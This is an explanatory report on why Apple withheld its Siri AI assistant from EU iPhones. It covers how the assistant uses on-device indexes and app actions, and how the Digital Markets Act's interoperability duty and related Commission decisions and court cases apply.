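# Apple's delay of Siri AI in the European Union

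## Siri AI and the European law that applies to the iPhone

Apple released Siri AI, the rebuilt version of its assistant, on 14 September 2026 with iOS 27, the latest iPhone operating system. It is not available on iPhones and iPads in the European Union. Apple blames the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that requires the largest digital platforms to open themselves to competitors. The European Commission, the EU executive body that enforces the law, says the decision is Apple's alone.

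In early October, Aymeric (2026) reported in *Siri AI* that the assistant was already answering in French on Macs sold in Europe but was still locked on iPhones. Understanding this difference requires knowing what Siri AI accesses when it carries out a request and how the DMA determines which products it applies to.

### The index and the actions

The older Siri mostly handled single commands, such as setting a timer or calling a contact. According to the press release *Apple introduces Siri AI, a profoundly more capable and personal assistant* (Apple, 2026), Siri AI can find a hotel confirmation number in an old email, answer a question about whatever is on the screen, or edit and share a set of photos. A layer that Apple calls the system orchestrator coordinates the work. It uses the Spotlight index, a searchable record of the user's own content, and the App Toolbox, a set of tools for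 acting inside apps. Apple says both work entirely on the device.

According to MacRumors, the index includes emails, text messages, files, photos and notes. Other companies' apps can add their content too, as Apple's developer talk *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas* explains. A developer describes each item in an app, such as a message, contact or calendar event, as an "entity" and ties it to one of Apple's ready-made categories, so that Siri can treat a message in an unfamiliar chat app as a message. Indexed entities can be searched by meaning. In the talk's example, a request for the messages with a friend "about movies" should find messages that mention film titles, even if none contains the word "movies". If an app's data is too large to index or is stored on a server, the app can run the search itself and return the results.

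Actions work the same way. Apple publishes templates for common tasks, grouped by type of app, and developers connect them to their apps' existing functions. An app that adopts the template for sending a message specifies that the action needs a recipient and some content. Siri handles the language, and the app sends the message when called. How far Siri AI reaches into other companies' apps therefore depends on how many developers do this work.

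### What runs on the phone and what runs elsewhere

Interpreting a loosely worded request requires a language model, and Apple uses several. Apple's technical account of its third generation of foundation models describes five, custom-built in collaboration with Google. Two of them run on the device. The smaller has 3 billion parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training. The larger has 20 billion, keeps most of them in flash storage and activates between 1 and 4 billion at a time. Only Apple's more powerful recent devices can run the larger model.

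The remaining three models run on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system for requests too demanding for the device. One is general-purpose, and another makes and edits images. The most capable, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, handles complex reasoning and "agentic tool use", in which a model chooses which software functions to call and in what order.

Google's Gemini technology went into the new models, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. Google's data centres also host the most demanding work, on Nvidia chips. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* cites a Bloomberg report that Google licenses a specialised Gemini model of about 1.2 trillion parameters to Apple for about $1 billion a year.

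Apple's safeguards are meant to prevent Google from reading the requests. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute so that a server keeps no data from a request after answering it, staff have no privileged access to a running machine, an attacker cannot target a particular user's traffic, and outside researchers can inspect the software. Apple says the same rules apply in Google's data centres, where it controls the software and iPhones will trust only software that Apple has cryptographically approved. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident ledger of the Google hardware involved. But in June it said the protections there were still "gradually ramping" towards the full set over the summer. Scientific American noted at the time that people would largely have to take Apple's word for the hybrid system's security until outsiders could examine it.

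Apple's privacy notice, dated the day of the September release, allows the company to record the approximate size of a request and its answer, the features involved and the time taken, but not the content. Users can turn on and export a log of what their device sends to the servers.

### "Send Anna the photo from last night's dinner"

A single request shows how these parts work together. Its likely path can be reconstructed from Apple's guidance to developers, although the exact path will vary with the device and the apps on it.

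The user holds the side button or says "Hey Siri", and then speaks. Siri AI receives the words and some information about what is on the screen. If the dinner photo is already open, Siri AI may not need to search for "the photo".

Siri then looks for a contact named Anna, and if the user knows two, it may ask which one. The user also hasn't named an app. The developer talk *Explore advanced App Intents features for Siri and Apple Intelligence* (Apple, 2026) described how Siri can choose one. When someone sends a message by hand, the app can report this to the system, which keeps it in a temporary transcript. After enough messages to Anna in one chat app, Siri may infer that this is the app to use.

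Finding the photo is harder, because nobody has labelled it "last night's dinner". The date narrows the search, and the semantic index then has to match the idea of a dinner to the pictures. The index can also hold a calendar entry for the restaurant or a message arranging to meet there, and either could help.

Siri then has to move the photo from one app to another, which Apple calls content transfer. The app that holds an item exports it in a form that other apps can read, regardless of how it will be used. Finally, Siri calls the chat app's send action with Anna as the recipient and the photo as the content. The chat app can send the message without appearing on the screen, and it returns a record of the message to the system.

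Siri may ask for confirmation before that last step because unintended side effects are "a known risk with Large Language Models", as the engineer who gave the talk put it. It can automatically ask before an action that affects the outside world or changes something the user shares with other people, but it may skip the question for private content. Apple's tools also will not build a messaging app that offers Siri a send action without a matching draft action, since a draft gives the user something to approve. Apple's system sets the rules for when to ask, which becomes important when the assistant belongs to another company.

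If the model on the phone cannot handle the request, the device sends it to Private Cloud Compute. A request that combines a contact search, a photo search and a send action looks much like the "agentic tool use" that Apple assigns to its largest model, so it might well pass through a Google data centre.

| Step | Data that Siri AI uses | Control that Siri AI has |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the request | Spoken words; items on the screen | The side button, the "Hey Siri" phrase |
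| Finding Anna | Contacts; the transcript of recent actions | Choice of contact and of messaging app |
| Finding the photo | The semantic index, including dates and the meaning of pictures | Search across all the apps that feed the index |
| Moving the photo | The image itself | Transfer from one app to another |
| Sending it | Recipient, image, any accompanying text | The messaging app's send action; the confirmation prompt |
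| Extra computing, if needed | Whatever the request requires | Choice between the phone and Private Cloud Compute |

An ordinary iPhone app has far less reach because iOS isolates apps from one another, and the user lets data through piece by piece, by picking a photo or granting access to contacts. Siri AI can work across apps because Apple built both the assistant and the operating system. It also combines private data, outside text and the power to act. That combination makes prompt injection, the hijacking of an AI system through text that it reads, a concern for any assistant of this type. The legal dispute is about whether Apple must let ChatGPT, Gemini or a start-up's assistant send Anna the photo too, and on what terms.

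### How the DMA chooses its targets

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) applies only to technology companies designated as "gatekeepers", and it covers only particular services of each one.

The Act lists ten kinds of "core platform service", among them operating systems, web browsers, online search engines and virtual assistants. A company becomes a gatekeeper if it has a significant impact on the EU market, runs a core platform service that is an important gateway between businesses and their customers, and holds an entrenched position or will foreseeably hold one soon. Since lawyers could argue over those phrases for years, the Act attaches numbers that create a presumption:

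- The company has had at least €7.5 billion of annual turnover in the EU in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and offers the same service in at least three member states.
- The service had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year.
- The service reached those user numbers in each of the last three years.

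A company that meets the thresholds has two months to notify the Commission, which then has 45 working days to designate it as a gatekeeper. The company can try to show that it isn't a gatekeeper despite meeting the thresholds. The Commission can also designate a company whose service falls short of them, after an investigation of factors such as how hard users find it to switch. In either case, the designation decision lists the services that count as gateways, and the gatekeeper has six months from the decision to comply with the law for those services.

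The Commission designated Apple as a gatekeeper in September 2023 and listed iOS, the App Store and the Safari browser. It added iPadOS in April 2024 after an investigation. iPadOS had too few end users in the EU to trigger the presumption, but the Commission found that the number was close to the threshold and likely to rise, that the number of business users was eleven times the threshold for that group, and that customers were locked in.

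macOS is not on the list. Nothing in the Act spares desktop computers, and the Commission designated Microsoft's Windows in the same round as iOS. The likely explanation is size: the Mac has a much smaller following in Europe than the iPhone or a Windows PC. Apple can therefore offer Siri AI on a Mac in Paris without owing rival assistants anything under the DMA, and it does. The exemption is not permanent. Apple would have to notify the Commission if macOS passed the thresholds, and the Commission could open an investigation before then, as it did with the iPad.

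Apple gave conflicting information about whether the Apple Watch would get Siri AI in the EU. Its June press release included the Watch among the devices that would. *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), an Apple statement from the same day, excluded the Watch because it needs a paired iPhone that also has Siri AI. Apple's Irish website also excludes it. The law therefore affects Siri AI on the Watch only indirectly, through the iPhone.

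### Article 6(7), clause by clause

The dispute centres on a duty in Article 6(7) of the DMA. The duty is owed to "providers of services and providers of hardware", a phrase broad enough to cover any developer of a competing assistant, large or small.

Article 6(7) requires access to be "free of charge", so Apple could not bill OpenAI for each search of the photo index. Elsewhere in the Act, a gatekeeper that has to share search data with rival search engines may do so on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms", which can include a price.

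The gatekeeper must provide "effective interoperability". The Act defines interoperability as the ability to exchange information and use it, so that hardware and software work together "in all the ways in which they are intended to function". It does not separately define "effective", but Article 8 requires a gatekeeper's compliance measures to be effective in achieving the law's objectives. Formal access would fail that test if a competing assistant could never deliver the photo. The wording alone does not settle whether access is effective if the assistant can find the photo but the user has to open the chat app and press send, or if it completes the whole task more slowly than Siri.

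The rival must get "the same hardware and software features" that are available to the gatekeeper's own services and that the operating system, or a designated virtual assistant, accesses or controls. Siri need not be a designated service for this to apply, because iOS already is. The duty covers features, so a competitor would bring its own model and ask for access to the semantic index, the app actions and the side button. A further sentence extends this access to companies that offer services alongside a core platform service. It applies whether or not the features "are part of the operating system", so Apple would gain little by arguing that the semantic index is a separate product.

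Because the DMA requires Apple to share "the same" features it gives Siri, the standard rises with whatever Apple gives Siri. The law has no fixed list of what an assistant must be able to do on an iPhone, so if Apple gives Siri nothing new in the EU, it has nothing new to share. Apple reads the law that way too, since its June statement dates the obligation from the moment Siri AI becomes available in the EU. Article 6(7) does not order any company to launch a product, and a gatekeeper that dislikes the terms of sharing a feature can withhold it.

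### The integrity proviso

Article 6(7) ends with an exception that lets the gatekeeper take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to stop a rival's access from damaging the "integrity" of its operating system, its virtual assistant or the features being shared, provided it duly justifies those measures. The European Commission repeats these conditions in its summary of the duty. Apple therefore has to identify a threat, show that the safeguard is needed to meet it, and show that no milder measure would be enough.

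The exception in Article 6(7) protects integrity, a term the Act does not define. Other provisions have broader exceptions. Article 6(4), on installing apps from outside the App Store, has a similar exception for integrity and another for measures that let users protect their security. Article 7, on connecting messaging services, allows a gatekeeper to protect the "integrity, security and privacy of its services". The narrower wording of Article 6(7) looks deliberate, which is awkward for Apple because its main objection is that rival assistants would put users' private data at risk.

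The narrow reading has limits. An assistant that an attacker has taken over, and that is altering files and account settings, arguably does compromise the integrity of the system's features. Article 8 also requires a gatekeeper's compliance measures to respect EU data protection law and cybersecurity legislation, so privacy is still relevant. *Interpreting the EU Digital Markets Act consistently with the EU Charters rights* (2023) warns that the law's true content may differ from what a superficial reading suggests, given the rights to privacy and data protection in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The paper also notes that even supporters of compulsory interoperability accept that it increases privacy and security risks. On balance, the text seems to let Apple impose real safeguards on rival assistants if it can justify each one. It is much harder to read the text as letting Apple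 refuse access altogether because some risk remains.

The law also has no general waiver. The Commission can suspend an obligation if exceptional circumstances outside the gatekeeper's control mean that compliance would endanger the economic viability of its business in the EU, and it can grant exemptions on grounds of public health or public security. Apple would struggle to justify either for a phone assistant.

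Under the Act, the Commission can specify what a particular gatekeeper must do to comply with Article 6(7). It does this by opening proceedings and, within six months, adopting a binding order called a specification decision. It must give the company its preliminary findings within three months and let third parties comment. A gatekeeper can also ask the Commission to examine a plan in advance, although the Commission may decline.

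### The fines

The Commission can fine a gatekeeper that breaks the rules, intentionally or through negligence, up to 10% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year. The limit rises to 20% if the Commission has found the same or a similar infringement, for the same core platform service, within the previous eight years. The Commission can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay to force a company to obey a decision, including a specification decision.

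Apple's sales in its 2025 financial year were about $416 billion. Based on that figure, the maximum fine would ordinarily be close to $42 billion, or about $83 billion for a repeat infringement, and the daily penalty would be up to $57 million.

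## The first delay and the orders to open iOS, 2024 to mid-2025

Apple had kept AI features off European iPhones once before. In early June 2024 it presented Apple Intelligence, a set of tools that could, for example, generate an emoji from a description or pass a task to ChatGPT. On 21 June it told the *Financial Times* that customers in the EU would have to wait. Apple blamed "regulatory uncertainties brought about by the Digital Markets Act", according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Features Not Coming to European Union at Launch* (2024). It also held back iPhone Mirroring, which shows an iPhone's screen on a Mac and lets the user control the phone from there, and an upgrade to SharePlay Screen Sharing, which lets people on a call see each other's screens.

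Apple told the German broadcaster DW that the law's interoperability duties "could force us to compromise the integrity of our products" and so put privacy and data security at risk. The exception in Article 6(7) also uses the term "integrity". The harm was still hypothetical, because the Commission had not yet specified what the article required of iOS. It did not open its first proceedings on the question until that September.

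Apple's concern is easiest to understand for iPhone Mirroring. The feature links two Apple devices, so a maker of Windows laptops could have asked for the same link, and with it a view of everything on the phone. It is less clear what a competitor would have demanded from the emoji generator.

Margrethe Vestager, then an executive vice-president of the Commission, called Apple's move a "stunning declaration" of how anti-competitive the company was, according to AppleInsider's *EU hits back at Apple withholding Apple Intelligence from the region*. The move suggests that Apple expected to have to share the features, but it doesn't show why Apple objected to sharing them. Apple could have made the same choice to protect its users' data or its lead over competitors.

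Apple Intelligence came out in the United States in late October 2024 and reached iPhones in the EU about five months later, in April 2025, with iOS 18.4. It is unclear why the delay ended. The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (2026) mentions "months of negotiations" but no concession by either party. There is no known record of Apple changing the product to suit the DMA, or of the Commission assuring Apple that competitors would have no claim to it. The five-month gap is therefore a weak basis for later forecasts about Siri AI. Other features remained unavailable after the release, and Apple was still withholding iPhone Mirroring from the EU in September 2025.

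### From a request form to two binding decisions

While European users waited for Apple Intelligence, the Commission was working out how Article 6(7) applied to iOS. Apple had chosen to comply case by case. A developer who wanted access to a feature filled in a form, and Apple decided whether to build a solution.

Apple had received 88 such requests by 31 August 2024, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Carrot of the European Commission's DMA Enforcement*. Apple could reject a request at the start if it considered it outside the scope of the article, or later if it judged that no effective solution was feasible. Kirkwood's *Civil Society Role Grows in EU's DMA Case Against Apple* (2026) explains that developers could not see beforehand which features they might get, and that Apple did not guarantee them an answer or a date. The German technology site heise reported that developers also needed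 a developer account, which cost $99 a year.

On 19 September 2024 the Commission opened two specification proceedings, one on how iOS works with connected devices such as watches, headphones and televisions, and the other on Apple's request process. The Commission sent Apple its preliminary findings on 18 December. It also published a draft of the device measures, *For public consultation in case DMA.100203* (2024), and received 63 contributions after asking outsiders whether the measures were effective, complete and feasible, and whether the timetable was right. Apple replied in January, and the Commission adopted both decisions on 19 March 2025.

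Neither decision fines Apple or finds that it broke the law. The Commission presented them as help, writing in *Commission provides guidance under Digital Markets Act* (2025) that it was "assisting Apple in its compliance". Apple opposed both. Daring Fireball's *EU Adopts New ‘Interoperability’ Requirements for Apple Under DMA* (2025) sided with Apple, arguing that the company's core strength is making devices that work better together than other companies' devices do, and that the EU had now made that strength unlawful. The Commission accepts that this integration gives users a seamless experience, but argues that it also locks them in. The decisions let Apple integrate its products as closely as it likes, provided other manufacturers can connect to the iPhone equally well.

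### The nine features

The connected-devices decision applies only to iOS and covers nine features. The Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 19 March 2025* (2025) describes the access that Apple must give, and its guide for businesses, *Apple specification proceedings*, lists the deadlines.

| Feature | What Apple must open to other companies | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| iOS notifications | Images, reply options and a choice of apps on any smartwatch, as on the Apple Watch | Most functions in beta by end of 2025; all by 1 June 2026 |
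| Background execution | Uninterrupted running of the iPhone app that serves a connected device | Some measures by end of 2025; all with iOS 27, by end of 2026 |
| Automatic audio switching | The information a headset needs to switch to whichever device is playing the most relevant sound | 1 June 2026; one function by 1 June 2027 |
| Peer-to-peer Wi-Fi | Fast direct connections to an iPhone without a local network | Wi-Fi Aware 4.0 standard with iOS 26; version 5.0 later |
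| Close-range file transfer | What an app needs to offer an alternative to AirDrop | Partly by 1 June 2026; all with iOS 27, by end of 2026 |
| Media casting | What an app needs to offer an alternative to AirPlay | With iOS 27, by end of 2026 |
| NFC reader/writer mode | Passing payment details to a ring or bracelet; reading physical payment cards | With iOS 26, by end of 2025 |
| Proximity pairing | Pairing that starts when the user brings a device near the iPhone | Beta by end of 2025; for users by 1 June 2026 |
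| Automatic Wi-Fi connection | Saved network names and passwords, with the same user permissions as for Apple's devices | By end of 2025; remaining data by 1 June 2026 |

Access to all nine must be free, fully documented and open to any type of connected device. It must also be as effective as the access Apple gives its own products, and Apple may not burden users of other brands with extra steps or more awkward settings.

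*Biting into better interoperability* (2025), on the competition-law blog Wavesblog, examines the Commission's fullest account of what equal effectiveness means, which is in the process decision. Apple may use a different technical method to give third parties a feature, but the feature must be the same. The Commission would compare properties including ease of use, set-up, data speed and energy consumption, so a connection that moved data more slowly than Apple's own would fall short. On this reading, it would count against Apple if a competitor's assistant could search the same photos as Siri AI but took noticeably longer because of the access Apple had provided.

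### Pairing a headset, from request to release

A new pair of AirPods starts pairing automatically when held close to an iPhone. Other headphones did not, and their owners had to download the manufacturer's app first.

Manufacturers had used Apple's request portal to ask for better connections. According to Wavesblog, the Commission treated those requests, comments from outside companies, and Apple's own proposals for solutions and deadlines as evidence that effective interoperability was missing. It therefore took the nine features out of the request process and ordered Apple to open them directly. Apple had to make pairing "as user-friendly and seamless" for other companies' devices as for its own.

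Apple had to give developers a test version of the pairing feature by the end of 2025. That December, MacRumors reported that iOS 26.3 was bringing AirPods-like pairing to other companies' devices in the EU, and heise later wrote that Apple had met its first interoperability deadlines. Apple had until 1 June 2026 to release the feature to users, a little over 14 months after the decision and 20 months after the Commission opened the proceedings. Headset makers would still have to add support to their own products.

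### Requests for everything else

For other existing features, a developer still has to ask. The process decision rewrote the rules for those requests on both iOS and iPadOS.

A developer who suspects that Apple's own products use a feature closed to others can now send Apple a "reference query". Apple must answer with a technical description of how the system enables the feature, and then make it available to all developers. Once the developer files a formal request, Apple has 20 working days to decide whether the request is eligible and 40 to provide a project plan. The developer can comment on the plan within five working days. Apple then has 6, 12 or 18 months to build the solution, depending on its complexity. Simple solutions go into the next interim update and harder ones into the next major version, with an overall limit of 24 months.

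If Apple refuses a developer's request, it must give its reasons immediately and notify the Commission. The developer has 15 working days to appeal to a review board inside Apple, which has 30 working days to rule. An independent conciliator can then examine the case, but the recommendation binds the parties only if both accept it. Apple pays the conciliation costs of small and medium-sized companies.

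Other rules address the difficulty of asking a competitor for help. Apple may not share confidential information from a request with the teams that build its own products. It must run a tracker where developers can follow their cases, and publish annual figures on requests and outcomes. If Apple retires a solution, it must give notice and keep supporting the solution for at least three more major releases. Most of these rules took effect on 20 May 2025, and the dispute procedures followed on 21 July.

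A start-up that filed a complex request in June 2025 could still have been waiting in June 2027. The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), which campaigns for software that anyone may use, study and modify, complained in April 2025 that the long deadlines would hurt small free-software projects, and noted that the Commission had loosened Apple's documentation duties since the draft.

In March 2026 FSFE reported that none of 56 formal requests from developers had led Apple to develop a new solution, according to The Next Web. Apple had publicly disclosed closing 16 of them, ten of which it had denied on technical grounds. FSFE opposes Apple in court. The new rules had also been in force for only ten months, so some requests may still have been within their permitted development time. By contrast, Apple delivered at least the first instalments of the nine features that the Commission had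 named and set dates for.

### What Apple owes when it adds something new

Under the March 2025 decisions, whether Apple must give companies competing with Siri AI access on the day its own product launches depends on what Apple has added.

If Apple adds a function to one of the nine connectivity features, it must offer that function to other companies once it becomes "available to Apple". For example, if the Apple Watch gained a new way to answer notifications, other watchmakers would be entitled to it as soon as Apple had it. The Commission provided no general phase-in for such additions. A similar rule applies to solutions that Apple builds in response to requests. When Apple improves its internal version, it must improve the public one "at the same time", so that others can start building the improvement into their products. These rules give competitors access on the same date as Apple,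 but their finished products may still come out months after Apple's.

Siri AI is a new product, not one of the nine features. The detailed request rules do not cover it either, because they apply only to features that existed when the Commission adopted the process decision. According to Wavesblog, the Commission expects "interoperability by design" for anything released later, meaning that Apple should build access for other companies into a feature from the start, without waiting for requests.

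The Commission's reasons amount to a criticism of the request system it had just approved. It said that requests cause delay and expense, and that developers have to guess which features Apple uses and may have to reveal confidential plans to a competitor. It also said that Apple keeps control over "whether, when and how" developers get access, and may have an incentive to refuse. The Commission tolerated requests for older features because Apple had designed them without outside access in mind, before Article 6(7) came into force. That reason hardly applies to an assistant that Apple announced in 2026.

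Neither decision contains an order to open Siri AI by a set date. But under the Commission's reading of Article 6(7) in both decisions, Apple should have access for competitors ready when a new feature launches. "By design" describes how the Commission expects Apple to build its products, and it is less exact than the "at the same time" rule for improvements. Apple could argue that it can design for access and still introduce it in stages. However, neither decision includes a transition period for new features, and the Commission said it would consider what Apple did with them when judging whether the company met the standard.

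The Commission allowed phase-ins only for known gaps in existing features. The longest, for one part of audio switching, runs to June 2027. Wi-Fi Aware 5.0 comes closest to an exception, since Apple must support it in the next iOS release, at most nine months after the specification is introduced. This gives Apple time to adopt an industry standard but doesn't let it use a new function first and share it later.

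In June 2026 Apple disclosed that it had proposed phasing in access for competing assistants over 18 months. The process decision allows the same period for the most complex development work, so it is reasonable as an engineering estimate. But the Commission had granted that period for features already on the market, and had asked for faster access to new ones.

### Apple's challenge in court

Apple challenged the March decisions at the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts in Luxembourg. It filed on 30 May 2025, according to iClarified's *Apple Appeals EU Order Requiring iOS Interoperability* (2025). MLex's *Apple appeals EU Commission decision on interoperability under DMA* (2025) reported two cases, T-354/25 and T-359/25. T-359/25 is about the request process. Apple also contests the technical measures for Wi-Fi, audio switching and pairing.

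Apple's most far-reaching argument is that Article 6(7) violates the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the principle of proportionality, under which a law may restrict freedoms no more than its purpose requires. If the article is unlawful, the decisions based on it are invalid too. Apple also argues that the Commission exceeded its powers. EU law allows the Commission to adopt measures that implement a duty legislators have already created, and Apple says these decisions went further. Finally, Apple says the Commission misread the article and made errors of law and fact in setting the timelines and requiring the technical references.

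Only the argument about fundamental rights would help Apple much with Siri AI. If the judges annulled the process decision because the Commission had overstepped its powers, Apple would escape the deadlines and the reference queries, but Article 6(7) would still apply to iOS.

The Commission had addressed many of these points in the process decision, as Kirkwood describes. It argued that the DMA expressly allows it to specify the duties in Article 6, and that what interoperability requires will differ from one gatekeeper to another. Apple runs a closed system and had taken no "proactive steps" to open it, so the Commission had to make the request process fair and transparent. The Commission also found that Apple had not shown how the measures would damage its intellectual property, since none of them would let developers copy Apple's technology or see its source code. This answers the concern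 about copying well, but it responds less fully to Apple's broader complaint that the law compels it to build and maintain access for competitors without payment.

Apple also asked the Commission to suspend some of the connected-devices measures, and the Commission refused on 4 August 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission rejects Apple’s requests for annulment of interoperability decisions*. Apple made the requests for five of the nine features, on grounds of data protection, security and intellectual property, the magazine of the online retailer Galaxus reported. The Commission called the arguments "generic and hypothetical" and said that only exceptional and unforeseeable circumstances could justify an exemption.

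Apple had already challenged the interoperability duty in Article 6(7) in an older case about its designation as a gatekeeper. On 8 July 2026 the General Court dismissed Apple's actions over the designation of iOS and the App Store, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital services* (2026). The judges held that a dispute about designation was the wrong place to contest the duty. They did not decide whether the duty is lawful, and Crofts (2026), in *EU’s gatekeeper law survives ‘illegality’ attack; Apple will get another swing*, expected Apple to have another chance to challenge it before long. FSFE's *Legal Corner* (2026) pointed out that Apple could also appeal the July judgment.

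Apple can make the argument again in its challenge to the process decision. In May 2026, the court allowed FSFE to join that case on the Commission's side, and FSFE still listed it as ongoing in July.

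## The dispute before Siri AI was announced, September 2025 to May 2026

While its court challenge was under way, Apple published *The Digital Markets Act's impacts on EU users* (2025), a statement dated 24 September. In it, Apple told European iPhone owners that the DMA was delaying new features and exposing them to new risks, but asked regulators only to "take a closer look". Apple (2025) went further the same day in its response to a consultation on the first review of the law, asking the Commission for the DMA to be repealed.

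### Apple's complaints

Apple first explained why it was withholding some features. It said Live Translation with AirPods, which translates nearby speech for the wearer, needed more engineering to prevent other companies from accessing the conversations. Apple also said it had found no secure way to offer iPhone Mirroring on other companies' devices. It gave a similar reason for withholding Visited Places and Preferred Routes, two Apple Maps functions that store location data. Apple said the Commission had rejected its proposals for protecting users' data, and that it would be illegal to release the features before other companies' products could use them.

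Apple's second complaint was about the DMA's requirement that it allow other app stores and payment systems. It warned of fake banking apps, disguised malware and confusing differences between stores, and objected to Hot Tub, a pornography app available through an alternative store. These complaints have little bearing on Siri because they concern other articles of the law.

Apple's complaint about data is closer to the later dispute. Apple said it had to meet "almost every request" from other companies, including requests for the full content of a user's notifications and for a history of Wi-Fi networks, which could reveal a visit to a fertility clinic or a courthouse. Apple also said the Commission had not accepted privacy or security as a valid reason to refuse.

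In its consultation response, Apple says the March 2025 decision on connected devices requires iOS to decrypt a notification before passing it to another company's watch, so that the watchmaker's app can process it. Apple says it can therefore no longer guarantee encryption all the way from the sender's server to the watch. This is its strongest privacy complaint, because it identifies a particular protection that the decision removes.

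Another of Apple's examples is weaker. In 2020 Apple built a system that let approved health apps record which phones had been near each other, so they could warn people about exposure to COVID-19. Apple argues that the Commission's approach would open such a system to social networks and advertisers. But Apple also says it did not let its own product teams use the system. Article 6(7) covers features available to the gatekeeper's own services, so it would seem not to cover a tool that no Apple service could use.

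Apple also argued that the law was reducing choice by making iPhones more like Android phones, and that Samsung, the market leader in Europe, did not have to follow the same rules. If the EU would not repeal the whole law, Apple wanted it to repeal at least Article 6(7) and three other provisions. Apple asked for an independent enforcement agency, a general proportionality test, and a rule stopping other gatekeepers from using the DMA to demand access.

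In the response, Apple warned that it might not be able to offer some products in the EU at all, "especially in fast-moving areas like artificial intelligence". It also said that it had repeatedly asked to launch new technology in Europe before opening it to developers, and that the Commission had refused.

### The Commission's reply

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied the next day that there was "absolutely no intention" of repealing the law, according to Naharnet's *Apple asks EU to scrap landmark digital competition law*.

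He said that nothing in the DMA required companies to lower their privacy or security standards. That is a fair reading of the Act, which allows safeguards for system integrity and leaves EU data protection law in force. But it doesn't resolve Apple's concern about decrypted notifications. A watchmaker that misused them could be breaking data protection law, but Apple would have lost a technical means of preventing the misuse.

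Regnier also disputed Apple's claim to have cooperated. He told Politico that Apple had contested "every little bit" of the law and, after two months of engagement, had "asked us to scrap everything" (quoted in 9to5Mac, *EU Commission responds to Apple’s call to scrap the DMA*, 2025). He suggested that Apple was defending its profits. Apple said it had held more than 200 meetings with the Commission. Both accounts could be accurate, since Apple could have met with the Commission often and still opposed the law.

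In these remarks, Regnier said that the law gave users more choice but did not otherwise directly address the complaint about delayed features. Apple's account of the timing is broadly consistent with the Commission's position in the March 2025 decisions.

He also left aside the complaint about Samsung. Apple's statement that the rules "only apply to Apple" is false as worded. Wolters Kluwer's *Gatekeepers Submit their DMA Compliance Reports* (2026) records that Alphabet, Amazon, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft also filed compliance reports in March 2026. Samsung's phones run Android, which belongs to Alphabet, one of these gatekeepers. Apple's complaint about enforcement is stronger. By its count, five of the Commission's first eight DMA investigations concerned Apple, which had also received the largest fine, €500 million in a case about the App Store.

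Apple had presented itself as speaking for European users, but BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, disagreed with the company. In *The Digital Markets Act is good for European consumers* (2025), BEUC regretted Apple's request and defended the DMA as a democratically adopted law that gives consumers more choice.

### What became of the withheld features

The consultation response lists more features than the public statement. It adds SharePlay Screen Sharing, which Apple had withheld since 2024, and the display of an iPhone's Live Activities, such as the progress of a delivery, on a MacBook.

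| Feature | Withheld from the EU since | Position by the end of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Intelligence on iPhone | June 2024 (announcement) | Released on 31 March 2025, with iOS 18.4 |
| Live Translation with AirPods | September 2025 | Released in December 2025, with iOS 26.2 |
| iPhone Mirroring | June 2024 (announcement) | No known EU release |
| SharePlay Screen Sharing upgrade | June 2024 (announcement) | No known EU release |
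| Visited Places and Preferred Routes in Maps | September 2025 | No known EU release |
| iPhone Live Activities on a MacBook | September 2025 | No known EU release |

Live Translation arrived about three months late. In September Apple had described it as a problem that would "take time to solve", but said it had found no safe way to share iPhone Mirroring or the Maps functions. These were among the features that remained unavailable. That gives some reason to take Apple's descriptions seriously, although Apple also decided how much engineering effort each feature received.

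### The 56 requests

Apple's claim that it had to grant almost every request is hard to reconcile with its own public tracker. A copy covering requests communicated up to 15 August 2025 lists 23 under the new procedure (Apple, 2025). Apple had closed 12 of them, three had reached development, and eight were still under review or in planning.

FSFE, which supports the Commission in court, used the same tracker and found that none of 56 requests had led to a new solution. FSFE's *Apple keeps challenging its interoperability obligations under the DMA* (2026), published on 20 April, covers requests that Apple received between May 2025 and 22 March 2026. Apple had closed 43 of them, but 27 were fully confidential, which left 16 with public reasons. Of those 16, Apple rejected ten on technical grounds, told two developers that a solution already existed, and found three invalid or outside the law's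 scope. FSFE's summary does not account for the sixteenth.

The individual cases show what the two sides disagree about.

| What developers requested | Apple's reason for refusing | FSFE's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Just-in-time (JIT) compilation, which speeds up code by translating it as it runs | iOS does not offer this to apps other than browsers | Apple's Safari browser uses it |
| Security tokens in Wallet passes, and a wireless protocol that Apple Wallet uses | The operating system does not control these features | Apple's documentation requires special permission for the wireless access |
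| Bluetooth LE Audio for research equipment | Apple's own products do not use the feature | Bluetooth Low Energy is part of iOS, and competing platforms offer comparable functions |
| Alternatives to Apple's push notification service (two requests) | The service is already open to developers | Apple defines the law's scope to suit its own design choices |

The JIT request came from iSH, an app that runs Linux programs on an iPhone. Its developers said their tests showed average speed gains of two to five times. They asked for the tool that Apple provides to browser makers, or something similar. Apple replied within a month that it offered no comparable app of its own and that JIT posed "major security risks" it could not effectively reduce.

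The disagreement depends on how one defines the feature. If it is JIT compilation in general, Apple's browser uses it, so iSH has a plausible claim. If it is JIT compilation for apps other than browsers, no Apple service has it, so Apple has nothing to share. Apple would find it much harder to make that argument against a competing voice assistant, because Siri is an equivalent service and would use the same features.

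Some of Apple's refusals look more ordinary. Microsoft made two requests for improvements to browsers built on Chromium, the software behind Chrome and Edge. Apple answered both by pointing to existing tools. For one, it added that Microsoft's trial code already appeared to work, although Microsoft had called that code a hack that the Chromium project would not accept.

Other requests support Apple's concern about sensitive data. One developer asked Apple to let apps send a user's phone activity to outside servers, including exactly when and for how long the user used each app. Apps would have needed the user's permission, but the data would still have been revealing. Apple had closed that request by mid-August, a month before it complained that it had to grant nearly everything.

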